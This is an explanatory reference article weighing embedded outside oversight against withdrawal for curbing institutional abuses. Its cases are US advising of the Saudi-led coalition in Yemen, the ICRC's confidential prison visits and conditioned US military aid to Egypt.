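# Staying inside or cutting ties: does embedded outside oversight curb abuses by powerful institutions better than withdrawal?

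## What staying inside and leaving mean, and how to compare them

Embedded oversight means placing outsiders inside an organisation for months or years, with access to its staff, records or operations, to reduce the harm it does. For example, foreign officers advise armies, inspectors work in prisons, and monitors work in police forces and banks. The main alternative is withdrawal, where the outsiders end or suspend the relationship because of how the organisation behaves. People who agree that an organisation is doing harm often disagree about which will reduce it, and some would stay only if the organisation accepted conditions.

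The United States faced this choice in Yemen. In 2015 it set up a planning cell to coordinate its help to a Saudi-led air campaign, including mid-air refuelling and limited intelligence-sharing. By August 2016 the war had killed nearly 4,000 civilians, according to UN estimates cited by The World (2016). Stewart (2016), in *U.S. withdraws staff from Saudi Arabia dedicated to Yemen planning*, reported for Reuters that the cell had by then shrunk from about 45 staff at its peak to fewer than five. A senior official quoted by The World wrote that US personnel had earlier advised the coalition on preventing civilian casualties. Anyone in Washington who wanted fewer civilian deaths could argue for more such advisers, on the grounds that planners take more care with an experienced colleague beside them. They could also argue for having none, on the grounds that American help made a lethal campaign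 more capable and more respectable.

### The roles, and what comes with them

An adviser is an outsider who works inside an organisation to help it change its practice, and who usually reports in confidence. A monitor also works inside, but checks conduct and reports to someone beyond the organisation, such as a court, a regulator or a foreign government. Advice reduces harm by helping people who would do better if they knew how, while monitoring restrains those who already know how but would otherwise not do it. One person can attempt both jobs, but staff are likely to tell less to someone who reports to a court. In AI policy, the equivalent is an evaluator, an outside body that tests an AI developer's models or safety practices. An evaluator counts as embedded when it works inside the company, as some developers began to allow in 2026.

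Leaving counts as withdrawal here only if the abuses are the reason for it. The Independent reported that American sources denied that criticism over civilian deaths was the reason for the cuts to the Yemen cell, and a spokesman for the US Fifth Fleet said the Saudis had stopped sending the same sort of requests for help. If he was right, the episode was not a withdrawal in this sense, even though nearly all the staff had left. The reason matters because an army is unlikely to change its conduct to win back advisers when their own spokesman says they left for lack of work.

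Conditional engagement means staying on stated terms and giving or withholding some benefit depending on the institution's conduct. In *A Roadmap for Better Choices from Security Partners*, Ross and Dalton (2020) borrow a typology from the scholar Svea Koch that sorts conditions by whether outsiders set them before the relationship begins or during it, and by whether they offer a reward or threaten a penalty. According to Ross and Dalton, the United States has nearly always imposed conditions on foreign armies during the relationship and threatened penalties. Conditional engagement becomes withdrawal when the outsiders carry out a threat to leave.

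Oversight usually comes with other support or benefits, and much of the argument about staying is really about those. Security assistance, meaning the training, equipment, money or advice that one state gives to another's armed forces or police, includes both sending someone to urge restraint and shipping bombs. *Partnering to Protect* (Lee, Schmitt and Tarini, 2019), a Harvard study of American partnerships, uses the term in a similarly broad way, for everything from contacts between individual soldiers to arms sales. In other settings, oversight may come with a loan or with prestige. For example, a factory that has passed an audit can show the certificate to its customers.

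Yemen shows why military support and work on civilian protection need separate treatment. Lewis (2019), in *Promoting Civilian Protection during Security Assistance*, an analysis for the research organisation CNA, found that American efforts to influence the coalition's campaign temporarily reduced the frequency of strikes that killed or injured civilians and improved understanding of what caused the harm. The US did not sustain those efforts, but arms sales and operational support continued, even as it struggled to track how the coalition used its weapons. The US therefore stayed involved as a military supplier while largely giving up its work on civilian protection.

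Lewis recommends something close to the reverse. When a partner's operations harm too many civilians, the US could reduce or halt operational assistance until the problem is fixed, while keeping the mentors or even adding more. This option is coherent, and a debate limited to "engage" and "disengage" leaves it out. But an army that has just lost its fuel and munitions might not keep welcoming the mentors.

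### Exit and voice

The standard terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which grew out of his work on the troubled Nigerian railways. Unhappy customers, employees or members of an organisation can use exit, ending the relationship and perhaps going elsewhere, or voice, complaining and pressing for repairs. Exit is powerful but rather blunt, because managers who see sales fall learn that something is wrong but little about what it is. Voice gives managers much more information, but it takes time, can bring reprisals, and often needs many people to act together. Critics of the book thought Hirschman made voice look easier than it is.

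Hirschman's most useful point here is that a credible threat of exit strengthens voice, but actual exit removes the people who were complaining. A supplier listens to the complaints of a large customer who could plausibly take the business elsewhere. But when the parents best able to press for reform move their children to private schools, the public school loses the people who might have forced it to improve. If the school also responds more to complaints than to falling enrolment, it may go on getting worse. Hirschman thought loyalty could help in such cases, because a reluctance to leave at the first sign of decline keeps critics in place long enough to be heard. He did not mean blind loyalty, which produces no complaints.

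A firm loses money when a customer leaves, but an overseer's departure hurts an organisation only if it also loses something it values, such as weapons, funds or a reputation for being open to inspection. Leverage is the ability to impose such a loss or withhold a benefit, and many overseers have very little. Some organisations would be glad to see them go. A prison governor who never wanted a monitor, for example, would welcome her resignation. Hirschman observed that autocrats have long let their critics emigrate, or ordered them to, as a comparatively civilised way of getting rid of them.

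A diner who leaves a bad restaurant can get a better meal elsewhere, but when a monitor leaves a prison, the prisoners remain. The people who suffer the abuse usually cannot leave and have little voice, and the outsider is choosing between exit and voice on their behalf.

What the outsiders themselves would lose by leaving also matters. Ross and Dalton hypothesize that rewards for good conduct work best when the donor does not need the relationship more than the recipient does. They argue that the US became so reliant on certain partners, such as Uganda's army and Saudi Arabia in Yemen, that it could not enforce consequences for bad behaviour. In Hirschman's terms, the US had voice but could not credibly threaten exit.

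### An accounting of the two options

The following sum, devised for this reference, separates the claims. It counts abuses over a fixed period, such as a year. The baseline is the number the organisation would commit if no outsiders were inside it or supporting it.

**Abuse if outsiders stay** = baseline − abuse deterred by detection − abuse prevented by advice + abuse enabled by added capacity + abuse enabled by borrowed legitimacy

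**Abuse if they leave** = baseline − whatever the organisation changes to win them back

Detection deters abuse when staff hold back because they might be seen and reported. Advice prevents harm caused by incompetence, such as leaving a hospital off the list of places that pilots must not hit. Added capacity makes abuse easier. Refuelling keeps more jets over their targets, and a better-trained police unit is better at whatever its commanders order, including abuse. Borrowed legitimacy is the hardest effect to observe. If respectable outsiders reassure a parliament, a donor or the public, people who might have stopped the abuse do not intervene.

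Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline is 100 abuses. Outsiders who stay deter 15 abuses and prevent 5 through advice, but their support enables 8 and their reputation enables another 4, so the total is 100 − 15 − 5 + 8 + 4 = 92. If they leave, the organisation avoids 10 abuses by cleaning up in the hope of getting them back, which brings the total to 90, slightly better than if they stay. If they stay but credibly threaten to leave, detection has consequences and deters 25 abuses instead of 15, so the total falls to 82, the lowest of the three.

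The baseline appears in both lines and cancels out. Staying is better whenever the abuse that outsiders deter and prevent, minus the abuse that they enable, exceeds the abuse the organisation would give up to win them back. In the first version of the example, 20 − 12 = 8 is less than 10, so leaving is better. With the threat, 30 − 12 = 18 is more than 10, so staying is better. How abusive an organisation is therefore affects whether to work inside it only through the other terms. For instance, a very brutal army may be harder to deter, or may make deadlier use of what it receives.

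The three positions depend on different terms. People who favour staying believe that deterrence and advice prevent a lot of abuse, and that the organisation would change little after a departure, perhaps because another patron is waiting. People who favour leaving believe that outsiders' support adds a lot to the organisation's capacity and legitimacy, and that outsiders who stay see mostly what their hosts show them. They need not believe that leaving reforms the organisation, because leaving is still better if support enables more abuse than oversight stops. The conditional position depends on the gap between 15 and 25, which reflects whether a threat makes detection more effective at curbing abuse.

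That gap depends on the threat to leave being believable. In the example it is, for outsiders who care only about abuse, because leaving leads to 90 abuses and staying without better behaviour leads to 92. Suppose instead that the organisation would change only enough to avoid 2 abuses after a departure. Leaving then leads to 98, so the outsiders would rather stay. The organisation can work this out too, and deterrence falls from 25 back to 15. The conditional position therefore relies on part of what advocates of leaving claim. The outsiders need either an organisation that minds losing them or a way of committing themselves in advance to go, which is one purpose of laws that cut off security assistance after serious abuses. The threat is weaker still when outsiders have other interests, since a government that needs an air base or an ally against terrorism will tolerate more abuse than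 the figures alone would justify.

The same invented numbers can describe the mixed arrangements that came up in Yemen.

| Arrangement | Sum | Abuses |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers and support both stay | 100 − 15 − 5 + 8 + 4 | 92 |
| Both go | 100 − 10 | 90 |
| Both stay, with a credible threat to leave | 100 − 25 − 5 + 8 + 4 | 82 |
| Overseers stay, material support stops | 100 − 15 − 5 + 4 | 84 |
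| Overseers go, support continues | 100 + 8 + 4 | 112 |
| Both go, but equipment and skills remain | 100 + 8 − 10 | 98 |

The fourth row is roughly what Lewis proposes, and the fifth is roughly what he describes happening once the work on civilian protection lapsed. The fifth is the worst with these numbers, and it is also easy to drift into, since advisers are simple to bring home and arms contracts run for years. The last row corrects the formula for leaving, which assumes that whatever the outsiders brought disappears with them. Soldiers keep their training and usually their rifles. With that correction, leaving gives 98 and staying gives 92, which reverses the answer. Evidence about refusing to enter a relationship may therefore be a poor guide to walking out of one after ten years.

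The sum treats every abuse as equal and covers only one period, although the benefits of advice and the damage from supporting a bad institution may both take years to appear. It also leaves out the view that helping an abuser is wrong whatever the total. Someone who holds that view may still want to know the total, but will not base the decision on it.

Comparing the two also requires deciding what to count. Lee and colleagues define civilian harm broadly, as physical injury from military operations or damage to personal or community well-being, so they include wrecked water systems and lost livelihoods. Much of that harm may be lawful. Lewis would also base decisions on harmful outcomes rather than proven breaches of the laws of war, because outcomes are easier to assess. Both approaches produce higher totals than a count of crimes, which could fall while the harm continued.

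### Two measurement traps

Nobody can observe how the same organisation behaves in the same year both with outsiders inside it and without them. Researchers therefore have to compare organisations that outsiders joined with ones they avoided or left, and the outsiders did not make those choices at random.

Lee and colleagues report a claim by some US officials that, in the fight to retake the Iraqi city of Mosul from the Islamic State group, Iraqi units that worked closely with Americans committed fewer abuses. The Americans' presence may well have restrained these units, but Americans may also have preferred to work with units that were already disciplined, or been required to. The same pattern would then appear even if their presence changed nothing. Suppose one group of units commits 60 abuses a year and another commits 100, and advisers go only to the first group and have no effect. Someone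 who simply compared the two groups would conclude that the advisers prevented 40 abuses a year. The claim also comes from the side that did the advising, and the study did not interview partner forces, who might have given a different account.

Selection can just as easily make oversight look useless or harmful. Courts and regulators tend to send monitors where conduct is worst, so monitored organisations will have worse records than others even if every monitor does some good. Timing also distorts comparisons. If monitors arrive at the peak of a scandal, abuse will probably fall somewhat afterwards with or without them. If outsiders leave when an army is already getting more violent, their departure may seem to have caused the violence that follows.

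The organisation being overseen also influences whether outsiders stay or leave. According to the Fifth Fleet spokesman, the American cell shrank because the Saudis asked for less help. A force that has stopped asking for help may differ in many ways from one that still wants it, and those differences could affect its later conduct whatever the advisers do.

In a fair test, the outsiders are present for reasons unrelated to how the organisation was going to behave. The best way to ensure this is to assign monitors by lottery. Failing that, researchers can use a rule or an accident of timing that sends monitors to one site but not to a similar one, and compare how the two change. Such opportunities are rare in wars but sometimes more common in the work of inspectorates and regulators, so prisons, police forces and banks are worth studying even if armies are the main concern.

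Comparing recorded abuses can also mislead, because monitors raise the share of abuse that gets recorded. Suppose monitors record 60% of the 82 abuses in the conditional case, which gives about 49 records. In the case of departure there are 90 abuses, but if only 30% are recorded without monitors, that gives 27. The organisation with less abuse then appears to have nearly twice as much. At those recording rates, monitors who halved true abuse from 90 to 45 would also produce 27 records, and so would appear to have had no effect.

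Leaving, by contrast, can look more effective than it is. Recorded abuse is likely to drop once the people who recorded it have gone, and the organisation can present the drop as reform. Researchers can guard against this by using sources that do not depend on the monitors, such as hospital admissions or household surveys, or by concentrating on deaths, which are harder to hide than beatings. Lewis recommends combining internal government data with third-party reports when investigators reconstruct particular strikes.

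He also asks governments to track both the number of incidents that harm civilians and the rate. For air strikes, the natural rate is the share that harm civilians, which can move in the opposite direction from the number. For example, a coalition might fly 1,000 strikes a year, of which 10%, or 100, harm civilians. Suppose a government's advisers then bring the rate down to 8%, while its refuelling allows the coalition to fly 1,500 strikes a year. The number that harm civilians rises to 120, even though the advisers can truthfully report that the coalition has become more careful.

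## The case for staying inside

The case for staying usually begins with access to information. An air force knows which aircraft flew, what they dropped and what the pilots believed they were hitting, while an investigator who reaches the crater a week later has to reconstruct the strike from fragments. The Saudi-led coalition in Yemen kept a spreadsheet with basic details of every strike, and Lewis reports that it sometimes shared this information when American officials made specific requests. But outside investigators still matter. When the coalition bombed a school bus in August 2018, the US government did not know the bomb was American until outside analysts worked it out.

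Insiders can also speak up before the harm happens. Lewis describes a strike on a vehicle in an urban area that caused civilian casualties the coalition could have avoided by waiting ten minutes for the vehicle to leave the area. An adviser can teach air force officers to wait in such cases, whereas a critical report a year later might only embarrass them. In January 2011, advisers from the US Joint Staff noticed civilian casualty rates worsening for several types of operation in Afghanistan. They alerted the headquarters of the international force there, which changed its practice, and the rates fell. Conditions were favourable in that case, because an American general ran the headquarters and it was already trying to reduce casualties.

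Defenders of engagement fear that leaving would throw away years of trust, since officers are unlikely to volunteer their mistakes to a stranger who may embarrass them. American policy in Yemen began from a similar view. Dafna Rand, a former State Department official, told Congress that the department had thought it best to work behind closed doors and build on its strong partnership with Saudi Arabia (Igoe, 2019, *USAID tried — and failed — to convince Saudi Arabia not to strike civilian targets in Yemen*).

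If the critics leave, the organisation may also replace them with a partner who asks fewer questions, though some kinds of help are harder to replace than others. Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon chief of staff, told Lee and colleagues that Saudi forces relied so heavily on American training and maintenance that they would struggle to operate without them. Another country could not quickly take over maintaining a fleet of American jets, but an air force that loses its adviser on civilian casualties can operate without one.

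Outsiders who leave also can no longer threaten to leave, and they can't see whether their departure changed anything. The loss of leverage is sometimes overstated, since the host may want them back, as the Saudis later did, and they can then withhold their return.

Lewis also thinks an army is most open to reform after an atrocity. In his account, the biggest American advances in protecting civilians followed notorious American strikes, such as the 2015 attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Governments are most tempted to pull out after an atrocity too, so advisers may leave in protest just as commanders become willing to listen.

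### The Red Cross and confidential access

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that visits prisoners of war and other detainees, has built much of its work on arguments like these. Its delegates ask to see every detainee in a place, talk to them without witnesses, and make repeat visits. They normally give their findings only to the detaining authority. The ICRC thus checks conduct as a monitor does but, like an adviser, reports to the organisation it has checked. In return for this discretion, governments and armed groups admit it to places closed to journalists and human rights investigators.

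The drawback of confidentiality is that people who could force a change may not learn what ICRC delegates know. Delegates saw ill-treatment at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq in October 2003 and raised it with the American authorities. The public found out the following spring, when photographs of the abuse reached the press. Earlier publicity might have stopped the abuse sooner, but the ICRC might also have lost its access to thousands of other detainees.

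The ICRC's published policy allows it to break its silence and denounce violations publicly as a last resort. The violations must be major and repeated, and either its delegates must have witnessed them or reliable sources must have established them. Confidential efforts must also have failed, and publicity must be in the victims' interest.

The ICRC also has a stronger case for staying than a military patron does. It supplies no bombs or fuel, so its presence adds almost nothing to anyone's capacity for abuse. A government can still cite the visits as evidence of its good faith, but that does much less harm than a patron does by keeping the government's jets flying.

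### An adviser in Riyadh

Yemen is the most detailed case of a military patron trying to restrain a partner through advice. When the American planning cell in Riyadh opened in 2015, its mandate did not cover civilian casualties. As concern grew about the bombing of hospitals and schools, the Pentagon sent lawyers and targeting specialists to review the laws of war and targeting doctrine with coalition officers. Lewis saw no sign that this general training affected the campaign.

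The State Department took a more specific step and sent Lewis himself. He had spent years analysing civilian casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, and joined the department in August 2015 as its senior adviser on civilian harm. In a 2018 article for *The Atlantic*, the journalist Samuel Oakford described Lewis's first visit to the coalition's air operations centre, after the coalition had bombed a wedding party. Lewis told more than two dozen officers and several generals about American mistakes in Afghanistan. One asked whether he meant accidents, and the officers then began to describe their own, with a frankness that astonished the American advisers in the room. At least some of the trust that supposedly takes years to build came from this one meeting, in which Lewis admitted his own side's failures first.

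Lewis stayed a week and returned in December, working with the coalition through visits rather than living in its headquarters. He found that strikes that harmed civilians tended to be "dynamic", meaning that a pilot and someone on the ground arranged them in real time. The people on the ground lacked the training of American air controllers and sometimes hurried the pilot. The coalition had a list of places not to strike, but pilots could not display it in their cockpits. They could check a location only by calling headquarters, and no rule required them to. Lewis taught officers to wait for a target to leave a populated area, to take more care over buildings that might hold unseen civilians, and to check the list.

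The coalition changed its rules of engagement. Lewis reports that from the end of 2015 until a ceasefire in April 2016, the coalition made fewer strikes on the most problematic types of target, and that problematic strikes fell moderately overall.

In the longer term, Lewis wanted the coalition to learn from its own errors. In February 2016 it announced an investigative body, usually called the Joint Incidents Assessment Team (JIAT), with members from several coalition countries. Lewis helped design it, modeled on similar teams in Afghanistan, and he and British military advisers trained its staff in May. The team was to examine disputed strikes, identify patterns and recommend changes.

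### The American retreat and return

The ceasefire also led the US military to reduce the planning cell. Lewis says the military stood it down because there was less bombing to advise on and the cell had already lasted longer than planned. Lee and colleagues instead say Washington cut the staff in response to civilian casualties. Reuters reported that the cell had 45 staff, but Lewis recalls about two dozen.

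Fighting resumed in August 2016, and within weeks the coalition had hit a hospital, a school and a potato chip factory. Lewis judges that problematic strikes returned to about their level before he arrived. In September the State Department stopped advising on operations but continued to help JIAT. Advisers who visited that month learned that JIAT's internal findings were more detailed and self-critical than its public summaries, which other Saudi officials had rewritten. But the Saudi military had no established process for acting on JIAT's recommendations.

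In October the coalition bombed a funeral hall in Sanaa, killing about 150 people. JIAT had already identified the same failings in earlier strikes. The White House concluded that the coalition was not taking civilian protection seriously and ended the mentoring altogether. It also refused a Saudi request for an American to help investigate the strike. The US government paused several arms sales but did not change its operational support.

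Lewis thinks this was the wrong way round. Worries about legal liability and reputation had already counted against the mentoring, although the government eventually concluded it carried no legal risk. Experts on the laws of war argued that advice on protecting civilians would probably be the US's best defence against accusations of complicity.

In February 2017 the coalition asked for more help with JIAT and with a national policy on civilian casualties. The State Department put the request on hold until the Saudis showed progress, while the new Trump administration went ahead with the precision-guided munitions that its predecessor had held back. Lewis lost his job during a wider purge of the department that year. The US later re-engaged, mostly through general training. In May 2017 it ran a targeting course that Saudi Arabia paid for, and in June it announced a $750 million training package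 for the Saudi air force. Lee and colleagues found no public information on whether the package changed Saudi conduct, and noted that civilian casualty rates rose after the purchase.

The August 2018 bus strike killed dozens of children. Defense Secretary James Mattis sent an American general to assist the Saudi investigation, according to Common Dreams (2018). Human Rights Watch (2018) reported that a JIAT legal adviser said the coalition should have struck the bus in an open area to avoid collateral damage. JIAT's officials had learned the principle of waiting for a better moment to strike, but they applied it to a bus full of schoolchildren. Lewis told PBS NewsHour that the basic problem was the choice of target.

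That September, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo certified to Congress that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were taking demonstrable steps to reduce civilian harm. In the same document, he conceded that casualties were occurring at rates that were far too high (Just Security, *Annotation of Sec. Pompeo's Certification of Yemen War*). Lewis pointed out that three of the four steps listed were more than two years old. The US was justifying its continued support partly with an advisory effort it had abandoned.

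The US stopped refuelling coalition aircraft in November 2018, but arms sales continued. The administration described the halt as a mutual agreement with Saudi Arabia, while advocates thought officials were trying to save face before Congress could force them to stop. Lee and colleagues cite some estimates that American tankers had refuelled only about 10% of coalition flights, but these included missions over Sanaa, where many strikes harmed civilians.

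### How good is the evidence of improvement?

The claim that mentoring worked rests on a tracking system Lewis improvised in late 2015. He compared reports from the press and campaign groups with the coalition's mission records, and American officers asked their Saudi counterparts about particular allegations. Nobody worked on this full time, and Lewis acknowledges that he could not verify the facts independently. His study gives no figures for the months before, during or after the mentoring, so readers have only his description of the improvement.

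The study includes annual figures from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data Project (ACLED), which compiles incidents from open sources. Lewis counted coalition operations and how many of them killed or wounded civilians. When a source mentioned wounded civilians without giving a number, he counted one, so the totals for the wounded are too low. The last column below is calculated from his figures.

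| Year | Operations recorded | Operations harming civilians | Share | Civilians killed | Killed or wounded | Killed or wounded per 100 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4,980 | 410 | 8.2% | 1,820 | 3,355 | 67 |
| 2017 | 4,458 | 375 | 8.4% | 1,448 | 2,148 | 48 |
| 2018 | 3,838 | 562 | 14.6% | 1,383 | 2,588 | 67 |

The table cannot test the effect of the mentoring because ACLED's data for Yemen began in January 2016, after Lewis had started work, so there is no earlier period to compare. The figures for 2016 also combine the mentored months, the ceasefire and the relapse. The table does show that the coalition did not become reliably safer for civilians in the years that followed. The average harmful incident had fewer victims in 2018, but harmful incidents made up a much larger share of operations, and the two changes cancelled out almost exactly.

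Even that comparison is rough. Lewis notes that the coalition did not regularly publish its number of strikes, so the table includes only operations that outsiders recorded. The fighting also changed in 2018, when the coalition launched an offensive to retake the port of Hodeidah. The offensive could have raised the share of harmful strikes regardless of what the coalition's officers had learned.

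Lewis was also assessing an effort he had taken part in, with help from a tracking system he had built and an investigation team he had helped create. He reported that the gains vanished within months, which suggests he was not only trying to flatter himself. His personal stake is a greater concern for his diagnosis that inexperience caused most of the harm, because that would mean mentoring was the right remedy and Washington was wrong to stop it.

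There are other reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Lewis arrived after a run of terrible strikes, when some improvement was likely anyway, and Britain was also pressing the coalition. A moderate fall in problematic strikes does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. In March 2016, during the months of reported improvement, the coalition bombed a crowded market and killed at least 97 people.

### Why the gains did not last

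Lewis calls the improvement temporary because it depended on particular officers changing how they worked, while the institution stayed the same. Many of them rotated to other posts during the ceasefire, and the officers who took over in August 2016 went back to the old habits. JIAT could have preserved the lessons, but nobody had to act on its findings, and Lewis suggests that senior leaders lacked the will to insist on it. He recalls that mid-level leaders at the operations centre supported the mentoring, but that efforts to get the Saudi defence ministry to fix the checks on dynamic strikes failed.

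On this account, the relapse began before the US cut off advice over the coalition's conduct. Operational advising lapsed with the ceasefire in April, problematic strikes resumed in August, and the State Department formally ended the advising in September. The sequence is therefore weak evidence about the effects of deliberate withdrawal. It is better evidence that the effects of a few months of advice can fade quickly. Supporters of engagement might take that as a reason to stay longer, and critics might take it as a reason not to expect much.

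Lewis draws a narrower conclusion than many people who favour staying. He argues that outsiders helped only when they used data to find a specific pattern of harm and then worked on that pattern. He found no benefit from simply being present, from personal relationships or from general training, although American and British leaders often said that the coalition behaved better than it would have without their influence. The statistical studies discussed later examine whether training changes armies more generally.

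Countries have reacted differently when the US refused them weapons, which matters for Lewis's proposal to cut military support but keep the mentors. Lee and colleagues report that Nigeria cancelled an American training programme after the US refused to let it have attack helicopters. But Saudi Arabia asked for more advice in February 2017, soon after the US blocked a sale of precision munitions, although by then it may have expected the new administration to allow the sale.

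### Incompetence or indifference

Radhya Al-Mutawakel, who leads the Yemeni organisation Mwatana for Human Rights, told Congress in 2019 that the coalition's problem was accountability, not training. She said that mass-casualty strikes often had no military target nearby that could explain them, and argued that the coalition could do much better if it cared.

Former American officials described similar experiences. Rand said that the choice of targets clearly became the problem, and that the coalition sometimes hit the wrong thing even after the US had told it what to avoid. Jeremy Konyndyk, who had run the US government's foreign disaster relief office, said that his colleagues gave the Saudis a list of humanitarian sites, but the Saudis tended to treat anything not on it as a permissible target. The Americans then added whole categories of site and specific roads. In 2016 the coalition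 destroyed bridges on the main route for food from Hodeidah to Sanaa, even though the Americans had specifically asked it to spare them. Destroying a series of bridges is hard to explain as the kind of mistake a pilot might make when chasing a vehicle without knowing that it has stopped beside a clinic.

JIAT did not solve the accountability problem. According to Oakford, it could not make policy and its recommendations appeared to have no legal force. Human Rights Watch found that it had failed to carry out credible investigations, and that victims it had recommended for assistance had received no redress. In the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Civilian harm and protection in Yemen*, Kristine Beckerle and Osamah Al-Fakih of Mwatana accuse JIAT of often whitewashing violations. They also credit public pressure for its creation, which makes it harder to count JIAT as a success for private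 advice. By 2018, US intelligence analysts had reported that coalition members were ignoring their own procedures for limiting civilian casualties, according to The Intercept's *U.S.-Backed Saudi Airstrike on Family With Nine Children Shows “Clear Violations”* (2018).

These accounts overlap. Rand agreed that many Saudi officers wanted to learn, and Lewis agreed that political will was missing at the top. Most plausibly, advice can prevent some accidents when officers are willing, but it does little about harm their leaders are prepared to accept. Lewis proposed that diplomats press for the same specific changes the mentors were recommending. Konyndyk thought the Saudis acted only when senior Americans made clear that ignoring them would have consequences, which is an argument for attaching conditions.

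### After the UN's experts left

Supporters of monitoring also have evidence from Yemen. In 2017 the UN Human Rights Council created a Group of Eminent Experts to investigate abuses by all sides, and in October 2021 it voted not to renew the group's mandate. Four months later the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation, reported that civilian casualties had almost doubled, from 823 dead and injured in the four months before monitoring ended to 1,535 in the four months after (AFP, *Yemen civilian deaths double since UN monitors removed*, 2022). The aid organisation blamed the removal of the experts and called for their return.

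These experts investigated and reported on the armies from outside, so their case bears more on scrutiny in general than on embedded oversight. But the figures came from the Civilian Impact Monitoring Project, according to Common Dreams (2022), so the experts' departure did not remove the people doing the counting.

The timing still does not prove that losing the experts caused the rise. The war escalated in January 2022, when the Houthis attacked Abu Dhabi with missiles and drones and the coalition bombed more heavily in response. Save the Children's *Yemen* counted 599 civilian casualties between 6 January and 2 February, almost three times the monthly average for 2021. If that count is comparable with the aid organisation's, the rest of the period had about 310 casualties a month, against 206 before the vote. Much of the increase therefore came in that month, though some came earlier.

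Casualties from air strikes rose the most, increasing 39-fold according to the version of the AFP report republished by the International Center for Transitional Justice. Air strikes can therefore have caused no more than 39 of the 823 earlier casualties, since otherwise the later air-strike casualties would exceed the later total. The experts' presence alone cannot explain why the coalition bombed relatively little before the vote, because they were also at work in 2018, when its strikes were doing enormous harm. Cause could even run the other way, because a government that expected to fight harder would have had good reason to want the investigators gone.

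## The case for leaving

When Pompeo certified in 2018 that the Saudi-led coalition was trying to protect Yemeni civilians, he could cite American advice that had largely ended two years earlier. Without that advice, he would have had less to cite, and Congress might have found it easier to stop the refuelling. People who favour leaving think outsiders often lend legitimacy in this way and also add to the organisation's capacity for abuse. If outsiders attach conditions to their help and then keep waiving them, the organisation learns that it can ignore the next set.

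Besides these claims about cause and effect, advocates of leaving usually make a moral one, that outsiders who help an abusive organisation share responsibility for what it does. The moral claim could be true even if the causal claims are false, and vice versa.

### Refusing to take part

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known example of the moral case for withdrawal in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, gets a job offer from a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he declines, a more zealous chemist will take the job. If only consequences mattered, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as distinct from what other people do after we refuse.

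Democracy for the Arab World Now (DAWN), an advocacy group, takes a similar view of American support for abusive governments in the Middle East. DAWN's *'Conditionality'* argues that the United States has a legal duty not to contribute to abuses, and should therefore end its support for governments that commit them systematically. It cites Section 502B of the Foreign Assistance Act, which prohibits security assistance to governments with a consistent pattern of gross human rights violations. DAWN does not expect a cut-off to produce meaningful reform. It thinks the duty holds even if Russia or China would provide the support instead, because the purpose is to end America's own contribution.

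Someone can also accept the causal claim and reject the moral one. A diplomat might think it acceptable to arm a harsh government for a good enough reason, yet favour suspending arms supplies because she expects this to get prisoners released. If the prisons stayed full, she would have been wrong, but DAWN would not, because it never predicted that a suspension would get prisoners released.

The moral claim still depends on some facts. Outsiders are complicit only if they contribute something, so DAWN's argument holds only if American support strengthens the governments that receive it. Refusing to take part can also hurt other people, as it would if a monitor resigned on principle and the guards beat more prisoners as a result. Williams accepted that such consequences could matter. In his other example, a captain will have twenty captives shot unless a traveller named Jim shoots one of them,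 in which case the other nineteen go free. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, though he denied that the answer was obvious.

### Military aid to Egypt

The United States has given Egypt more than $90 billion in aid since 1946, before adjusting for inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Egypt* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Aid rose sharply after Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979. Military aid was about $1.3 billion a year for decades, and Congress provided $1.375 billion for 2026. All of it pays for weapons and services from American companies. In return, the United States gets fast passage for its warships through the Suez Canal and help in mediating with Hamas, among other things.

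American governments have repeatedly withheld part of their aid to Egypt over human rights and then relented. In July 2013 the Egyptian army overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, and weeks later soldiers and police killed at least 1,150 demonstrators. The Obama administration withheld cash, tanks, helicopters, missiles and fighter aircraft, but restored the aid in 2015, citing the fight against Islamic State militants in Sinai. In 2017 the Trump administration froze $195 million. It wanted Egypt to downgrade its ties with North Korea, repeal a law restricting non-governmental organisations, and resolve the cases of 43 NGO workers convicted in 2013. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo released the money eleven months later without specifying any progress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *The human rights situation in Egypt is getting worse*.

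Congress has also written its own conditions on military aid to Egypt into the annual budget. *Human Rights Conditions on U.S. Military Aid to Egypt* (Binder and Cole, 2024) describes the conditions for fiscal year 2023, which covered $320 million of the $1.3 billion. For $225 million of that, Egypt had to strengthen the rule of law, protect free expression, hold abusive officers accountable, and investigate killings and disappearances. It also had to compensate Americans whom its military had injured, and let US officials regularly monitor the aid where Egypt was using it. The secretary of state could waive all these requirements on national security grounds. He could not waive the conditions on the other $95 million, which required clear and consistent progress in releasing political prisoners, due process for detainees, and an end to the harassment of American citizens.

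The condition on access matters because US support for Egypt comes with little oversight. The US has officers and diplomats in Cairo, but nobody comparable to a prison monitor. A secretary of state waived the conditions on the $225 million, including the one that would have let Americans see how Egypt used American weapons.

The secretary decides on each fiscal year's money about a year after that year ends. The table shows the outcomes in millions of dollars and draws on Binder and Cole for all but the last diversion.

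| Fiscal year | Conditioned | Withheld or diverted by the administration | Blocked by members of Congress | Conditioned money left for Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 300 | 130 | 0 | 170 |
| 2021 | 300 | 130 | 75 | 95 |
| 2022 | 320 | 85 | 235 | 0 |
| 2023 | 320 | 95 | 0 | 225 |
| Total | 1,240 | 440 | 310 | 490 |

Egypt lost a total of $750 million over these four years, the same figure that the Congressional Research Service gives. The US therefore did not always waive the conditions. The loss was about 60% of the conditioned money but only about 14% of all US military aid to Egypt, because the conditions covered only about a quarter of that aid.

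Egypt's government would also have found it hard to tell why it was losing aid. For the 2020 money, the Biden administration demanded that Egypt close a long-running criminal case against non-governmental organisations and free, or drop charges against, 16 people. When Egypt missed the deadline, the $130 million went to climate projects in the Pacific, and the reason for that loss was clear. A year later, the administration certified enough progress on political prisoners to release $75 million, but Senator Patrick Leahy blocked it because he saw no such progress.

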